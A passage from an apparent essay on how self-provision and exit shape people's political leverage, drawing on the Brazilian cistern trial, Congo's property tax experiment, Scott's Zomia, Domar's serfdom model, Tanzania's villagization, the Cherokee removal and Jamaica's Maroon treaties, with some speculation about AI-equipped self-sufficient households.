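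Construction began in January 2012, and the municipal elections took place that October. Interviewers visited soon after the elections and again a year later. By the first visit, 67.5 percent of the households in the cistern group had a cistern, but so did 20.2 percent of the others, mostly because the federal government was paying other contractors to build them. Bobonis and colleagues compared households by the group the draw had put them in, whether or not they had received their cisterns. The effects in the table are therefore probably smaller than the effect of having a cistern.

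| Outcome | Level for comparison | Effect of the offer of a cistern |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a politician for a private benefit | 17.7% of the group without the offer | Down 3.0 points |
| The same, among people who talked with a politician at least monthly | 28.5% of the group without the offer | Down 10.9 points |
| Asked for a private benefit other than water | 14.6% of the group without the offer | Down 2.7 points |
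| Asked for a public good, such as a better road or clinic | 2.7% of the group without the offer | No clear change |
| Voted for the incumbent mayor | 45% of votes cast for a candidate, among all voters | Down 10.1 points |
| Turned out to vote | About 83% of all registered voters | No clear change |

The offer reduced requests for private benefits by 17 percent overall, and by 38 percent among people in regular contact with a politician. People without such contact asked about as often as before. Requests for things other than water also fell, presumably because a family with water can cope better with its other troubles. The reduction was as large in 2013, when there was no election, as in 2012.

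The ballot is secret, so the researchers used official results from 909 electronic voting machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor was running again. Brazilian officials assign every voter to a machine. Within a polling place, chance determined how many of the study's participants at each machine came from the cistern group. For each additional person from that group, the mayor received about 0.1 fewer votes, and the challengers gained about as many.

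Bobonis and colleagues compare the arrangement between politicians and poor families to insurance. The vote is the premium, which a family gives at every election, and a request for help is the claim, which it makes only when something goes wrong. A family with another way to cope with drought can stop trading its vote for help. This would explain why the cisterns affected votes more than requests.

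The researchers also checked several other explanations. People in the cistern group did not think worse of the mayor's honesty or competence. Campaign workers visited them and offered them gifts as often as they did others. Candidates from the president's party did not gain votes, which they might have if people had credited the federal government for the cisterns. People who already had doubts about the mayor seem to have felt freer to act on them. Bobonis and colleagues see a parallel in Uganda, where an earlier study suggested that economic independence frees poor people to support the opposition.

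The voting estimate is less certain than the one for requests. Its standard error is 5.8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. If cisterns had no effect on votes, the chance of such a result would be about 4 percent under a more cautious statistical test. In a wider sample of 39 municipalities, which included places where an ally of the mayor ran in the mayor's place, the reduction was 7.6 points.

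The trial was also too small to change an election result. It built an average of 14 cisterns in municipalities of 49,000 people. Each person in the cistern group took about a tenth of a vote from the mayor and gave about a tenth to challengers, so overturning a majority of 500 in a two-candidate race would take 2,500 such adults, or about 1,000 households at two and a half adults each. Politicians would surely notice that many cisterns and might look for something else to offer. The researchers say that the effect of a larger programme on politicians' behaviour remains unknown.

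The cisterns protected families from a mayor who could withhold water. The trial did not examine whether mayors governed better as a result. The families did not use their new freedom to ask for more public goods, such as roads or clinics.

The families did not become self-sufficient either. Other people had paid for the cisterns, and during the drought families filled them partly from water trucks. In 2012, households in the cistern group received an average of 4,000 litres from trucks in the driest places and 1,750 in the wettest. The cisterns still helped, because a family that can store a delivery does not have to ask for water again the next week. So partial self-provision can be enough to reduce a politician's power over a family.

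An open model might do something similar for people who depend on a councillor to read an official letter or fill in a form, but it could not provide the medicine and treatment that made up many of the requests in Brazil.

### A property tax in Congo

In Brazil, people gained political freedom when they needed less from politicians. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, they became more politically active when the government asked them for money.

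The experiment took place in Kananga, a provincial capital of about a million people. When provincial borders changed in 2015, the provincial government lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, 40 percent of its revenue. It turned to a property tax that hardly anyone had ever paid. From April to December 2016, collectors went door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the money on the spot. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. In the other neighbourhoods, the government still expected owners to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost nobody did.

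In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel compared taxed and untaxed neighbourhoods, 356 in all, after violence had made it impossible to survey another 71. The tax campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. To measure voice, Weigel arranged with the government to record who attended town hall meetings about taxes and spending, and who submitted an anonymous evaluation of the government to a locked box in the city centre. Owners in both groups received the same invitations and forms.

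In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 percent of owners did at least one of these things. The campaign raised this by 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. The share who did both rose by 77 percent, from a base of 3.5 percent. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in motorcycle taxi fares and lost time. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

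Only 12 percent of the questions at the meetings were about how the tax worked. Most speakers wanted public works or more say in government before they would pay. One said, "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing, so why should we pay?"

Participation depended on whether the government had registered people as taxpayers, and those who had paid the tax were no more likely to participate than those who had not. Weigel thinks bargaining is the best explanation, because someone who has received a tax demand but has not paid has something to withhold. But some people who had already paid also took part, so bargaining probably doesn't explain all of the participation. The campaign also convinced residents that the government was collecting more money and losing less of it to corruption, which may have made it seem more worth talking to.

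ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in developing countries, says comparisons between countries, case studies and other kinds of experiment also support a link between taxation and political participation. The Kananga experiment does not show that participation improved the government. The province was a democracy only on paper, and the authorities had cancelled the 2016 and 2017 elections. But the government badly needed revenue, so residents had some reason to think it might listen.

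### Households that neither pay nor ask

The two experiments differ in who could withhold something from whom, which makes them easier to reconcile. A cistern took away a Brazilian mayor's power to withhold water from a family, and a household that no longer needs such favours can vote as it likes. Homeowners in Kananga could withhold taxes from the government, but only after it had asked for them, so a household that no longer owes taxes has lost something to bargain with.

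Self-provision tends to protect people from political threats while also giving them fewer occasions to notice what government does. Suppose a couple grow most of their food, earn too little to pay income tax, teach their children at home with an open model and get their electricity from solar panels on the roof. No councillor can threaten to cut them off. But the tax office has no reason to write to them, and they have nothing to complain about at the school or the power company, so they may be among the last to notice if the government gets worse.

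The Kananga results suggest that such a couple would participate less in politics but would not stop altogether. In the untaxed neighbourhoods, where almost nobody paid the property tax, 16 percent of owners still went to a meeting or handed in an evaluation. The experiment measured the effect of a first tax demand, and the effect of removing one could be smaller, because people who have paid taxes and attended meetings for twenty years may keep attending after the bills stop.

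Owning land would also keep the couple in touch with the government, because they would usually still receive a property tax bill, however little they earned or bought. This tax can drive farmers off valuable land, but it may also keep them interested in politics.

The couple might also become politically active at a different level of government. People in Kananga's taxed neighbourhoods reported less contact with their local city chiefs, and Weigel suggests that they had shifted their attention to the provincial government. Withdrawal could instead shift attention towards local matters. Residents of an off-grid village may argue every week about the shared battery and the order of the harvest, and have little time left for national politics. However much influence they have in the village, its council cannot repeal a national law.

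### What leavers keep

The political effect of withdrawal depends heavily on whether the people who withdraw keep their vote. Suppose a mayor leads the only challenger by 100 votes, and 60 people who have always voted for the mayor lose patience. If they move away, the mayor still wins by 40. If they stay and switch to the challenger, the mayor loses by 20, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. If people who already opposed the mayor move away, the mayor's lead grows. Emigration can therefore make a bad mayor safer, while people who stay and rely on their own cisterns can still help vote the mayor out.

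But they can also use their votes against the people who still depend on a public service. Parents who teach their children at home still vote on the school budget, and may see little reason to pay for a new school roof. Homeowners with solar panels could likewise vote for a council that promises to stop subsidizing the grid, which the utility's remaining customers still need.

Contact with the remaining users makes this less likely. Parents who have taken their children out of a school but still have coffee with the neighbours will hear that the classroom roof leaks. A farmer who asks a model about pesticides avoids the adviser's waiting room, but also misses the conversation there and may never learn that everyone else has been getting bad advice. Even from America, some Swedish emigrants wrote home about wages there, and their letters could strengthen a labourer's bargaining position in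 Sweden.

What a freed voter can achieve also depends on whether elections are competitive. On the voting machines in the Brazilian study, challengers received 55 percent of the votes cast for a candidate, so a family that abandoned the mayor could vote for someone with a reasonable chance of winning. If the mayor had controlled the count, the cistern would still have spared the family a humiliating request for water, but it would not have given them any say in who governed. The East Germans of 1989 had no competitive election, and prevailed by protesting in the streets in large numbers when the state was visibly losing people it needed.

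## How people have kept out of the reach of states

The East Germans who left in 1989 moved from one state to another. For much of history, people could also escape a ruler by moving somewhere that no state controlled, and some communities stayed out of reach for centuries. The best-known account of how they did so is *The art of not being governed*, by the political scientist James C. Scott (2009). Its subject is Zomia, a recent name for the highlands that stretch from central Vietnam to northeastern India, which cover 2.5 million square kilometres and have about 100 million inhabitants. The valley kingdoms saw the hill peoples as leftovers from a time before rice-growing and Buddhism. Scott argues that they descend from people who fled the valleys over the course of two thousand years to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war.

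### Hills, root crops and loose villages

Delalande (2013) explains in *Zomia, Land Without State* that Southeast Asian rulers had plenty of land but too few people to work it. So they tried to settle people in the valleys to grow irrigated rice, which needs many workers and keeps them close together. A rice field stays in the same place every year, so officials can record who farms it. The grain ripens above ground, all at once, and keeps for months, so soldiers can find it, measure it and carry it off.

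*Legibility* is Scott's word for how easily a state can see, count and record people, land and output. *Appropriability* is how easily someone can seize or tax output, given how people grow, store and move it. Valley rice was legible and appropriable, but life in the hills was neither.

Mountains made it harder for states to control people. Scott measures distance in travel time, and by that measure a hilly district a few kilometres from the court could be further away than a valley several hundred kilometres down a river. If a porter carries 25 kilograms of grain and eats one kilogram a day, the round trip from a village two days' walk away uses up 4 kilograms and the ruler receives 21. From a village ten days away the ruler receives 5, and beyond twelve and a half days nothing arrives. A mountain path that triples the walking time can therefore make a nearby village not worth taxing. Rivers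 have the opposite effect, because a boat with a small crew can carry tonnes of rice downstream.

Root crops made the tax collector's journey even less worthwhile. Hill farmers cleared a patch of forest, planted it for a while and moved on. They could leave cassava or sweet potatoes underground in scattered plots until they wanted to eat them. A tax collector would have had to find the plots, dig up the roots and carry them home before they rotted. Fresh roots are also about 70 percent water, so a porter's load of cassava contains roughly half as much energy as a load of grain. Scott calls this kind of farming "escape agriculture" in *Stilled to silence at 500 metres*.

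Scott sees a similar purpose in how hill people organized themselves. Their villages were small and fairly equal, people moved between them often, and some changed their ethnic identity within a generation. Colonial officials found hamlets where several peoples with different languages lived side by side, and complained that nobody would stay put. A conqueror could use a kingdom's tax registers and give orders to its nobles, but in the hills he might find no register and no chief whom anyone obeyed. According to Delalande, Scott even thinks some hill peoples gave up writing on purpose, because they could more easily adapt a spoken history to new circumstances and alliances. In Akha and Wa legends, their ancestors once had writing and lost it.

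### Leaving instead of arguing

In his 1978 paper on exit and the state, Hirschman collected anthropologists' reports of small bands, mostly in thinly populated forest or savannah, whose members dealt with bad leadership by leaving. Nambikuara families in Brazil left a chief who gave too many orders, kept too many women for himself or failed to find food in hard times. They then joined a band they thought was better run. Mbuti bands in the Central African rainforest moved camp every month and used the move to separate people who had quarrelled.

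The Nambikuara chief's followers had real leverage over him. His position depended on them, they could feed themselves elsewhere, and he had no means of stopping them from leaving. In terms of the game between a citizen and a government, both *E* and *L* were high and seizure was impossible. Hirschman had little direct evidence of how bands reacted to losing members. He reasoned that some must have improved in response, because otherwise the best-run bands would eventually have absorbed all the others. But he added that this may not have happened because bands worked badly above a certain size.

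Because these societies settled every serious quarrel by splitting up, they did not build large armies, and Hirschman concludes that they were no match for the centralized states that arose elsewhere.

Hirschman also warns that free land does not guarantee freedom. If labourers can leave and farm for themselves, a lord who wants cheap labour has a strong reason to enslave them, and some scholars have used plentiful land to explain slavery. He thinks plentiful land can lead either to statelessness or to a highly coercive state, depending on other conditions. Southeast Asia had both stateless peoples and coercive states, sometimes within a few days' walk of each other.

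### Grain and the tax collector

Scott's argument about crops is the easiest part of the theory to test with numbers. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that the type of crop mattered more than surplus in determining why farming led to states in some regions and not in others. The usual explanation is that productive farms created a surplus, which could feed kings and soldiers. But people who live on grain have to store it between harvests, and a ruler can take it from the store even if they have no surplus. A smaller farming population then survives on what remains.

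Their first test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of pre-industrial societies, mostly as observers described them in the 19th and early 20th centuries. It ranks political organization on five levels, from villages with no higher authority to large states. A state may make its subjects grow grain, so simply comparing grain growers with other societies could mislead. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used climate data to calculate how many more calories a hectare could yield under grain than under roots, and used this difference to predict which societies would grow grain. Growing grain as the main crop raised a society by about 1.2 levels, roughly the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom or from a large chiefdom to a state. Once they took grain into account, the productivity of the land made no clear difference.

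They also looked at where cities arose in the ancient world. They divided the land into squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, and checked which wild relatives of modern crops could grow in each. By AD 400, 21 percent of the squares with wild relatives of grains but none of root crops had a city, compared with 1.3 percent of the other squares.

Another test uses the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Maize, potatoes and cassava left the Americas, and wheat and rice arrived there, which increased the advantage of grain over roots more in some countries than in others. Government later became more centralized in the countries where that advantage increased more. After New Guinea received the sweet potato in the 17th century, its harvests, population and pig feasts all grew, but its highlanders remained divided into small warring groups.

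Women in present-day Malawi, especially single women, often grow bitter, toxic cassava because thieves are less likely to steal it, even though making it safe to eat takes much more work.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than it first appears. In a 2023 replication that reuses the original title, *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues reproduced the main result from the Ethnographic Atlas but found it fragile. When they capped the most extreme 3 percent of values for grain's advantage, the estimated effect fell by half and could easily have been due to chance. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more complex governments whether they grew grain or roots. The replication did not re-examine the tests based on ancient cities and the exchange of crops.

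Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate which traits appeared first. Grain most likely came before states, as the grain theory requires, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. A critique, *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses*, argues that this method cannot identify causes, and Opie and Atkinson say that their model's assumptions limit any causal conclusion, so the study does not settle why states arose.

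Ease of escape may matter as much as the crop. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro pointed out that defeated villagers in the Amazon could move elsewhere and live about as well as before. In Peru's valleys, where states did arise, mountains, desert and sea shut people in. Mayshar and colleagues reply that people in those valleys relied mostly on maize and people in the Amazon on root crops, so the crop could explain the same contrast. *The Origins of States*, an essay on new research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, gives Carneiro some support. They found that states emerged faster in rich environments that were hard to leave, and that the type of crop did not determine where states emerged.

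Altitude protected people in Southeast Asia because the rulers lived in the lowlands. But the Incas ran a powerful state from the Andes, while no major state emerged in the Amazon lowlands. The Incas grew maize, and they made potatoes, a root crop, storable by freeze-drying them.

Scott and the economists broadly agree on the effects of root crops but disagree on whether those effects are good. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops "a curse of plenty" that prevented states from forming and held back economic development.

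### What historians object to

Scott's history is more controversial than his mechanism. Sadan (2010), a historian who has studied the language of the Jinghpaw, a hill people of northern Burma, objects that the book relies almost entirely on secondary sources, nearly all in English. It also leaves "the state" largely undefined, although the term covers governments as different as Tibet's and British India's. Some of the facts fit the theory badly. In the 1820s, close relatives of the Jinghpaw were living in the lowlands of Assam. Many Jinghpaw chiefs could read and used writing to deal with neighbouring powers. The British colonial army was keenest to recruit from the peoples of the area's highest mountains, who by Scott's theory should have been the hardest to reach.

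Hill people also had rulers. New Mandala's review of the book mentions that *muang*, political units led by Tai speakers, once covered much of Zomia. The historian Victor Lieberman, whom Delalande cites, notes that hill communities could be violent and were less equal than Scott often suggests.

The hill peoples lived partly by trade with the valley states, so they had not simply withdrawn from them. They sold forest products in the valleys and, according to a review in Connections, also raided for slaves and sold them to the valley states. Scott acknowledges this exchange and insists that hill and valley societies can only be understood together.

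The most important disagreement is about motive. Delalande objects that Scott interprets almost everything, from sweet potatoes to kinship, as a deliberate choice to avoid the state, and leaves little room for climate or inherited custom. Scott himself stresses that many people came to the hills as refugees from war. A refugee may plant cassava because it grows quickly and needs little work, and become hard to tax without intending to.

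Cassava is equally hard to seize whatever the farmer's reasons for planting it, so this objection matters less for self-provision than for the claim that Zomia proves ordinary people prefer freedom from the state to its comforts. Many people went back down to the valleys, and Scott says movement in both directions was normal before the Second World War.

### After 1945

Scott writes that avoiding the state "used to be a real option" and is quickly ceasing to be one, even in the hills. *The Invention of the Tribe*, a summary of his argument, lists what let governments after 1945 reach places that had once been too expensive to control: railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and information technology. Governments moved lowlanders into the hills, campaigned against shifting cultivation and resettled people in permanent villages.

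Sadan asks why Scott's theory should stop applying in 1945, since war and world trade had disrupted life in the hills long before then. If that is right, the refuge was never as complete as Scott suggests and disappeared more gradually. Either way, it depended on travel and communication being difficult, and both have become easier almost everywhere.

### Solar panels, computers and surveillance

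A household that provides for itself with AI owns nearly the opposite of a hill farmer's equipment.

| | Hill farm growing roots | Household with solar panels and an AI computer |
|---|---|---|
| What an official can see | Small plots in the forest, with the food underground | Panels on the roof, visible from the air |
| What an official can take | Heavy roots that soon rot | Equipment that lasts for years and is easy to sell |
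| What the family can take when it leaves | Tools and planting material | Model weights and a computer, but hardly the panels, battery or workshop |
| What records exist | Few or none | Land title, purchases, payments and perhaps a building permit |

The 7 kilowatts of panels on the Maltese house in Kleinebrahm's study would cover about 35 square metres. They would fill nearly 400 pixels in the sharpest commercial satellite images, whose pixels are about 30 centimetres across. The equipment indoors is less visible but well worth taking. A $4,000 computer is worth as much as 16 tonnes of wheat at $250 a tonne, and a collector could carry it out by hand.

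Some of what the household produces is, like cassava, harder to seize than grain. The household uses its electricity within hours, and nobody can confiscate the advice a model gave last week. But a government can still take or tax the machines that produce both.

A state has to know what people produce before it can tax it. In *Transparency, Appropriability and the Early State*, Mayshar, Moav and Neeman propose that the extent of a state depends on how transparent production is. Automated surveillance makes production more transparent at low cost. Suppose 1,000 of a region's 100,000 houses each owe $1,000 in unpaid tax on solar equipment, and sending an inspector to a house costs $200. Visiting every house would cost $20 million and bring in $1 million, so the tax office does nothing. Software that searches aerial photographs then picks out 2,000 houses, 900 of which owe the tax. Visiting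 these costs $400,000 and brings in $900,000, so the tax is now worth enforcing, even though neither the law nor the households have changed.

French tax officials have done much the same with swimming pools. By 2022, software on trial in nine of the country's departments had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools in aerial photographs. Those pools were worth about €10 million in tax.

States can also learn about people from payments and official files. *High Modernism made our world*, an essay on Scott's work, explains that in his account long-distance markets, like governments, rely on standardized abstractions to represent the world. A village that sells software to pay for medicine needs customers, invoices and a bank account, so it becomes legible through trade even if no official ever visits.

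Governments can also use records in ways that people did not expect when they supplied them. Many immigrants without legal status in the United States had filed tax returns for years. In April 2025 the tax agency agreed to help immigration officers find people they were trying to deport, and that August it gave them about 47,000 addresses. A federal judge blocked the data sharing in November. Also in April 2025, the immigration agency hired the software company Palantir, for about $30 million, to build a system that would help it choose whom to arrest and track who had left.

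Finding people is still easier than controlling them. Someone has to drive to the house, and officials can refuse or run short of time, at least until machines can do that work as well. People can also rely on courts, as the immigrants did, but legal protection can require being known to the state. A hill farmer was safer if no official had written down his name, whereas a tenant with a thirty-year lease needs a court to recognize both the tenant and the lease, and a village that wants to keep its land needs a title in the public register. Self-providers who depend on the law therefore have good reasons to be legible to the state, and must hope that the government uses what it knows lawfully.

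### Whether flight made rulers milder

In theory, the chance to escape should restrain a ruler who needs subjects. In a model by Mayshar and colleagues, farmers can grow either grain, which a ruler can tax, or roots, which nobody can take. Suppose a field yields food worth 10 if planted with grain and 7 if planted with roots. Farmers switch to roots if the tax is more than 3, so the ruler can take at most 3. If governing costs more than 3 per field, no state can survive there. Farmers in the model are better off where a state exists, because the ruler keeps to a fixed tax rate and protects them from bandits.

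Some of the history fits this picture. Scott describes the early valley states more as courts that people could join by adopting their language and religion than as conquests. New Mandala notes that "Yao", the name of one hill people, was originally a Chinese administrative label for people who owed relatively little forced labour. That suggests officials demanded less at the edge of their reach, though it doesn't show whether they also demanded less in the valleys.

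But rulers could capture replacements for the people who fled. Connections reports that valley states got much of their population by raiding the hills for slaves, and that slaves were the region's main "cash crop" for centuries. Scott calls captives a successful state's "working capital". Thai and Burmese rulers tattooed their taxpayers, which presumably made runaways easier to recognize.

Raiding for captives weakens a subject's threat to leave, because the ruler can replace whoever goes. Raiders looked for captives in the same hills that sheltered runaways. Suppose a farmer's future taxes and labour are worth 20 to a ruler, and concessions worth 8 would keep the farmer from fleeing. If seizing and guarding a captive who would do the same work costs 5, the ruler does better to let the farmer go and raid for a replacement. If it costs 12, the ruler does better to make the concessions. The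 ruler therefore has no reason to concede more than a replacement would cost.

The evidence for raiding is much stronger than the evidence for mild government. Fleeing protected many people, as long as they also escaped the raiders, but it probably gave those who stayed in the valleys only modest leverage. A stricter test would compare the taxes of villages a day's walk from the hills with those of villages deep in the plains. If flight restrained rulers, the villages near the hills should have paid less.

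A modern government could replace the people who leave with machines instead of captives.

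## What rulers did to communities that withdrew

A ruler who cannot easily replace the people who leave can try to forbid them to go. Russian peasants could still change landlords in 1550, but by 1650 they were serfs. They lost the right to leave during the same century that Russia conquered vast stretches of thinly settled land, which gave them more places to go.

### Free land and bound workers

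Domar (1969) explained this with a simple model in *The Causes of Slavery*. The model was one of the sources for Hirschman's warning that free land does not guarantee freedom. Suppose land is plentiful and a family can grow food worth 100 a year on its own plot. A landowner who wants the family's labour has to pay it 100 as well, and so keeps nothing. If the government reserves all the land for landowners but still lets workers move, landowners who are short of workers will bid against one another until pay is close to 100 again. If the government also forbids the family to move, the bidding stops, and the landowner can leave the family the 50 it needs to survive and keep the other 50.

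Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work never exist together, though any two of them can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but few people who lived off rent. Russia had free land and a large class of landowners, and its peasants lost their freedom.

A better exit payoff may not make rulers behave better, because it can also give them more reason to prevent exit. The good plot that would let the family leave is also the reason a landlord gains 50 a year by forcing the family to stay. If the family could grow only 50 by itself, it would work for a landlord for 50 and nobody would need to force it to stay. For this reason, Domar expected population growth to end serfdom once workers had become so numerous and so poor that free ones cost hardly more than serfs.

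In Russia, war created the class of landowners. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for about half of the sixteenth century, and fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Taxes could not pay for the armies these wars required, so the government gave its soldiers estates and expected them to live off the peasants there. But after 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. The soldiers wanted the government to stop them. The great magnates preferred free movement because they could offer peasants better terms than poor soldiers could, but they had lost much of their power by the early seventeenth century.

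Peasant villages also objected when members left. A village owed its taxes jointly, so everyone who stayed had to pay more until the next census. A utility's remaining customers could similarly come to object to households disconnecting from the grid, and might support a fee for leaving.

VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the Black Death as the main objection to Domar. The plague left Western Europe with much more land per worker after 1350, yet serfdom there declined because peasants could move to farms that had lost their tenants. Domar knew this and had no good economic explanation. He guessed that English landowners could not agree on what to ask of the government, since those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He also accepted that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom, because the government's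 decision matters too.

A later study, Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?*, compared 11,349 serf villages under the same political system, in Bohemia in 1757. It found more coercion where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more abundant. Landlords therefore do seem more inclined to use force when labour is scarce, but whether they can depends on who controls the government.

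### Tanzania's new villages

In the 1970s Tanzania's government wanted crops more than labour. It needed grain for the towns, and cotton, coffee and cashew nuts to sell abroad. Most Tanzanians farmed small scattered plots by hand, and if the official price for cotton was too low, they could plant more maize and eat it. Tripp (1997) recounts in *Changing the Rules* that the political scientist Goran Hyden called such farmers an "uncaptured" peasantry. Hyden thought African rulers could not develop their economies because they could not make the peasants depend on their policies.

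From 1967 Tanzania's government encouraged people to form *ujamaa* villages, which were supposed to farm cooperatively, but after six years less than 20 percent of the population lived in villages. The government then forced people to move, which raised the share to about 80 percent in two years, according to Mlay in *Environmental implications of land-use patterns in the new villages in Tanzania*. Mapolu reports in *Tanzania* that the government moved up to nine million people between 1973 and 1975, and that 13 million were living in the new villages by 1976. Officials used violence in some places. More than three quarters of the moves covered 10 kilometres or less.

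The government said it could provide water, clinics and schools only if people lived together, and some villages did receive them. Mapolu thinks the real purpose was control. The government also abolished the elected district councils in 1972 and the cooperatives through which farmers sold their crops in 1975. State agencies then bought the harvest directly. They paid maize growers about a third of what consumers paid for the flour, often with a promissory note instead of cash.

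Farmers resisted quietly, as they had under colonial rule, when some who had to plant cotton boiled the seed so that it would not grow. This time they uprooted coffee trees to make room for food, burned cashew trees and sold grain on the black market. The government's purchases of food crops fell by about 70 percent in two years.

| Crop | Tonnes the state bought, 1978–79 | Tonnes the state bought, 1980–81 |
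|---|---|---|
| Maize | 223,000 | 105,000 |
| Rice | 52,000 | 5,000 |
| Millet and sorghum | 98,000 | 0 |

These figures cover only the crops that reached the state, so they leave out, for example, maize that farmers ate or sold to neighbours. Mapolu considers a kind of peasant go-slow the main reason for the decline, but there were others. Mlay blames the location of the villages, because officials preferred sites near a road even where the soil was poor. In Rufiji district, officials moved rice growers off the river's flood plain to drier ground where wet rice would not grow, then discouraged them from farming the plain in case they moved back. Some of the growers needed famine relief.

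Export crop output also declined, falling by about half per person between 1970 and 1982. *Tanzania's Experience with Trade Liberalization* attributes the fall to low official prices, an overvalued currency and inefficient state buyers, along with drought and worse terms of trade. Low prices reduced output largely because farmers could switch to other crops, so this explanation overlaps with the go-slow. But farmers would have sold less even if none had meant to resist.

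The government began to retreat in 1982, when it decided to bring back local councils and cooperatives. During the 1980s it effectively gave up the village policy. Tripp describes similar pressure in the towns. In the early 1980s, when private buses were illegal, a police officer stopped a minibus that was taking about forty people to work in Dar es Salaam. The passengers were strangers, but they began singing and clapping as if they were a family on the way to a wedding, and the officer had to let the driver go. The government legalized private buses in 1986. In 1991 it allowed party members and officials to earn money on the side, and by 1992 it had accepted rival political parties.

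Tanzania's farmers had some leverage because the state needed their crops and forcing them to move did not make them sell more. The rules also changed for everyone, including people who had never grown cotton. But the change took most of a decade, and it also took pressure from foreign donors, who pushed the government into an agreement with the International Monetary Fund in 1986. Tripp doubts that the reforms would have been as fast or as extensive without the donors.

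Providing for themselves also led people to demand less of the government. Real wages fell by 83 percent between 1974 and 1988, and the government cut food subsidies and social spending, yet town dwellers hardly protested. More than 90 percent of household income came from small informal businesses, such as baking and tailoring, so a poor pay rise mattered less. People did fight the government when it interfered with those businesses.

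### The Cherokees and their land

Russian landlords and Tanzanian officials both needed the people they coerced. In *Class Counts* (1997), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright reserved the word *exploitation* for cases like these, in which the powerful live better because other people work for them, and so need those people to survive and keep working. He contrasted this with oppression in which the powerful want something their victims have, usually land, and would be better off if the victims were not there. Exploited people keep some power because they can work slowly or badly, as Tanzania's farmers did, but people whose labour isn't needed can't gain power by withholding it. Wright compared South Africa, where white settlers depended on African labour, with North America, where settlers mostly wanted the land.

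An 1835 census counted about 16,500 Cherokees in Georgia and three neighbouring states. They fed themselves from their own farms and had a written constitution, an elected government and a newspaper printed partly in their own script. White Georgians wanted their land for cotton, especially after prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. The Georgians already had labour, much of it enslaved, so it would hardly have affected them if the Cherokees had refused to work for or trade with them.

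Georgia declared that its laws applied in Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying in court against white people. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president negotiate treaties to move the eastern nations beyond the Mississippi. The Cherokees could not vote, but they petitioned Congress, lobbied in Washington and sued. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the state distributed the land to white Georgians by lottery.

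In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed a treaty that gave up all Cherokee land in the east for $5 million. A protest against it carried some 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, with exactly the number of votes required. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up most of the Cherokees who remained, held them in camps and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 people died in the camps or on the way.

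The survivors kept their own government in the west until Congress dismantled it around 1900. Several hundred Cherokees managed to stay in the mountains of North Carolina, on steep land that few planters wanted, and their descendants still live there. A white merchant whom they had adopted as a boy bought farms for them in his own name because their title was insecure.

The removal did not make the federal government treat other nations any better. Between 1830 and 1850 it expelled roughly 60,000 people from the Southeast, including Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles. White voters had little reason to object, since many of them received the land.

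If an automated economy's demand for land and energy keeps growing, self-sufficient households could end up in a position closer to the Cherokees' than to that of Tanzania's farmers. Unlike the Cherokees, most of them would have a vote, and those who own their land would hold titles that courts already enforce. But the Cherokees won their case in the Supreme Court, and the ruling did not help them while the president and Georgia's voters wanted them gone.

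### The Maroons' treaties

In Jamaica, several communities of people who had escaped slavery kept their freedom by becoming useful to the government they had escaped. These people and their descendants, called the Maroons, lived in the mountains, where they grew food, hunted and raided plantations. The British fought them through most of the 1730s but could not defeat them.

On 1 March 1739 the British made a treaty with Cudjoe, who led the Maroons in western Jamaica, and a few months later a similar one with those in the east. Cudjoe's people received their freedom and 1,500 acres. They could raise cattle, grow crops such as coffee and tobacco, and sell them in the towns. In return they had to hunt down runaways, help suppress slave revolts, fight foreign invaders and keep a road open to their settlement. Two white men would live among them as the governor's representatives. Cudjoe could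 punish his own people, but only a colonial court could sentence them to death.

The treaties protected perhaps a thousand people, while about 100,000 others in Jamaica remained enslaved. The treaties were a major concession to the Maroons, but they also helped the British keep everyone else enslaved. The mountains became more dangerous for runaways because the Maroons, who knew the hiding places best, now earned rewards for bringing them back. During a large uprising in 1760, a Maroon marksman killed its leader, Tacky. By 1800 the island had around 300,000 enslaved people.

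Even for the Maroons, protection lasted only while the colony thought it worthwhile. In 1795 a court in Montego Bay had two men from Cudjoe's old town flogged for stealing pigs, and the man who whipped them was a runaway whom the Maroons had once caught. The town's complaints grew into a war, and the governor brought in a hundred hunting dogs from Cuba. The Maroons surrendered after a general promised that they could stay in Jamaica, but the colony deported more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia. They later moved to Sierra Leone, where, almost as soon as they landed, the British used them to put down a revolt by other settlers.

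Other Maroon towns had stayed out of the war or helped the colony, and they kept their land. The town of Accompong still holds land under its treaty and claims a right to govern itself, which the Jamaican government disputes.

Enslaved Jamaicans, who had no treaty, eventually did more than the Maroons to change British policy. Up to 60,000 of them joined a revolt that began at Christmas 1831. The colony crushed it with Maroon help, but the revolt and the brutal reprisals strengthened the British antislavery campaign, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833.

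### Markets in North Korea

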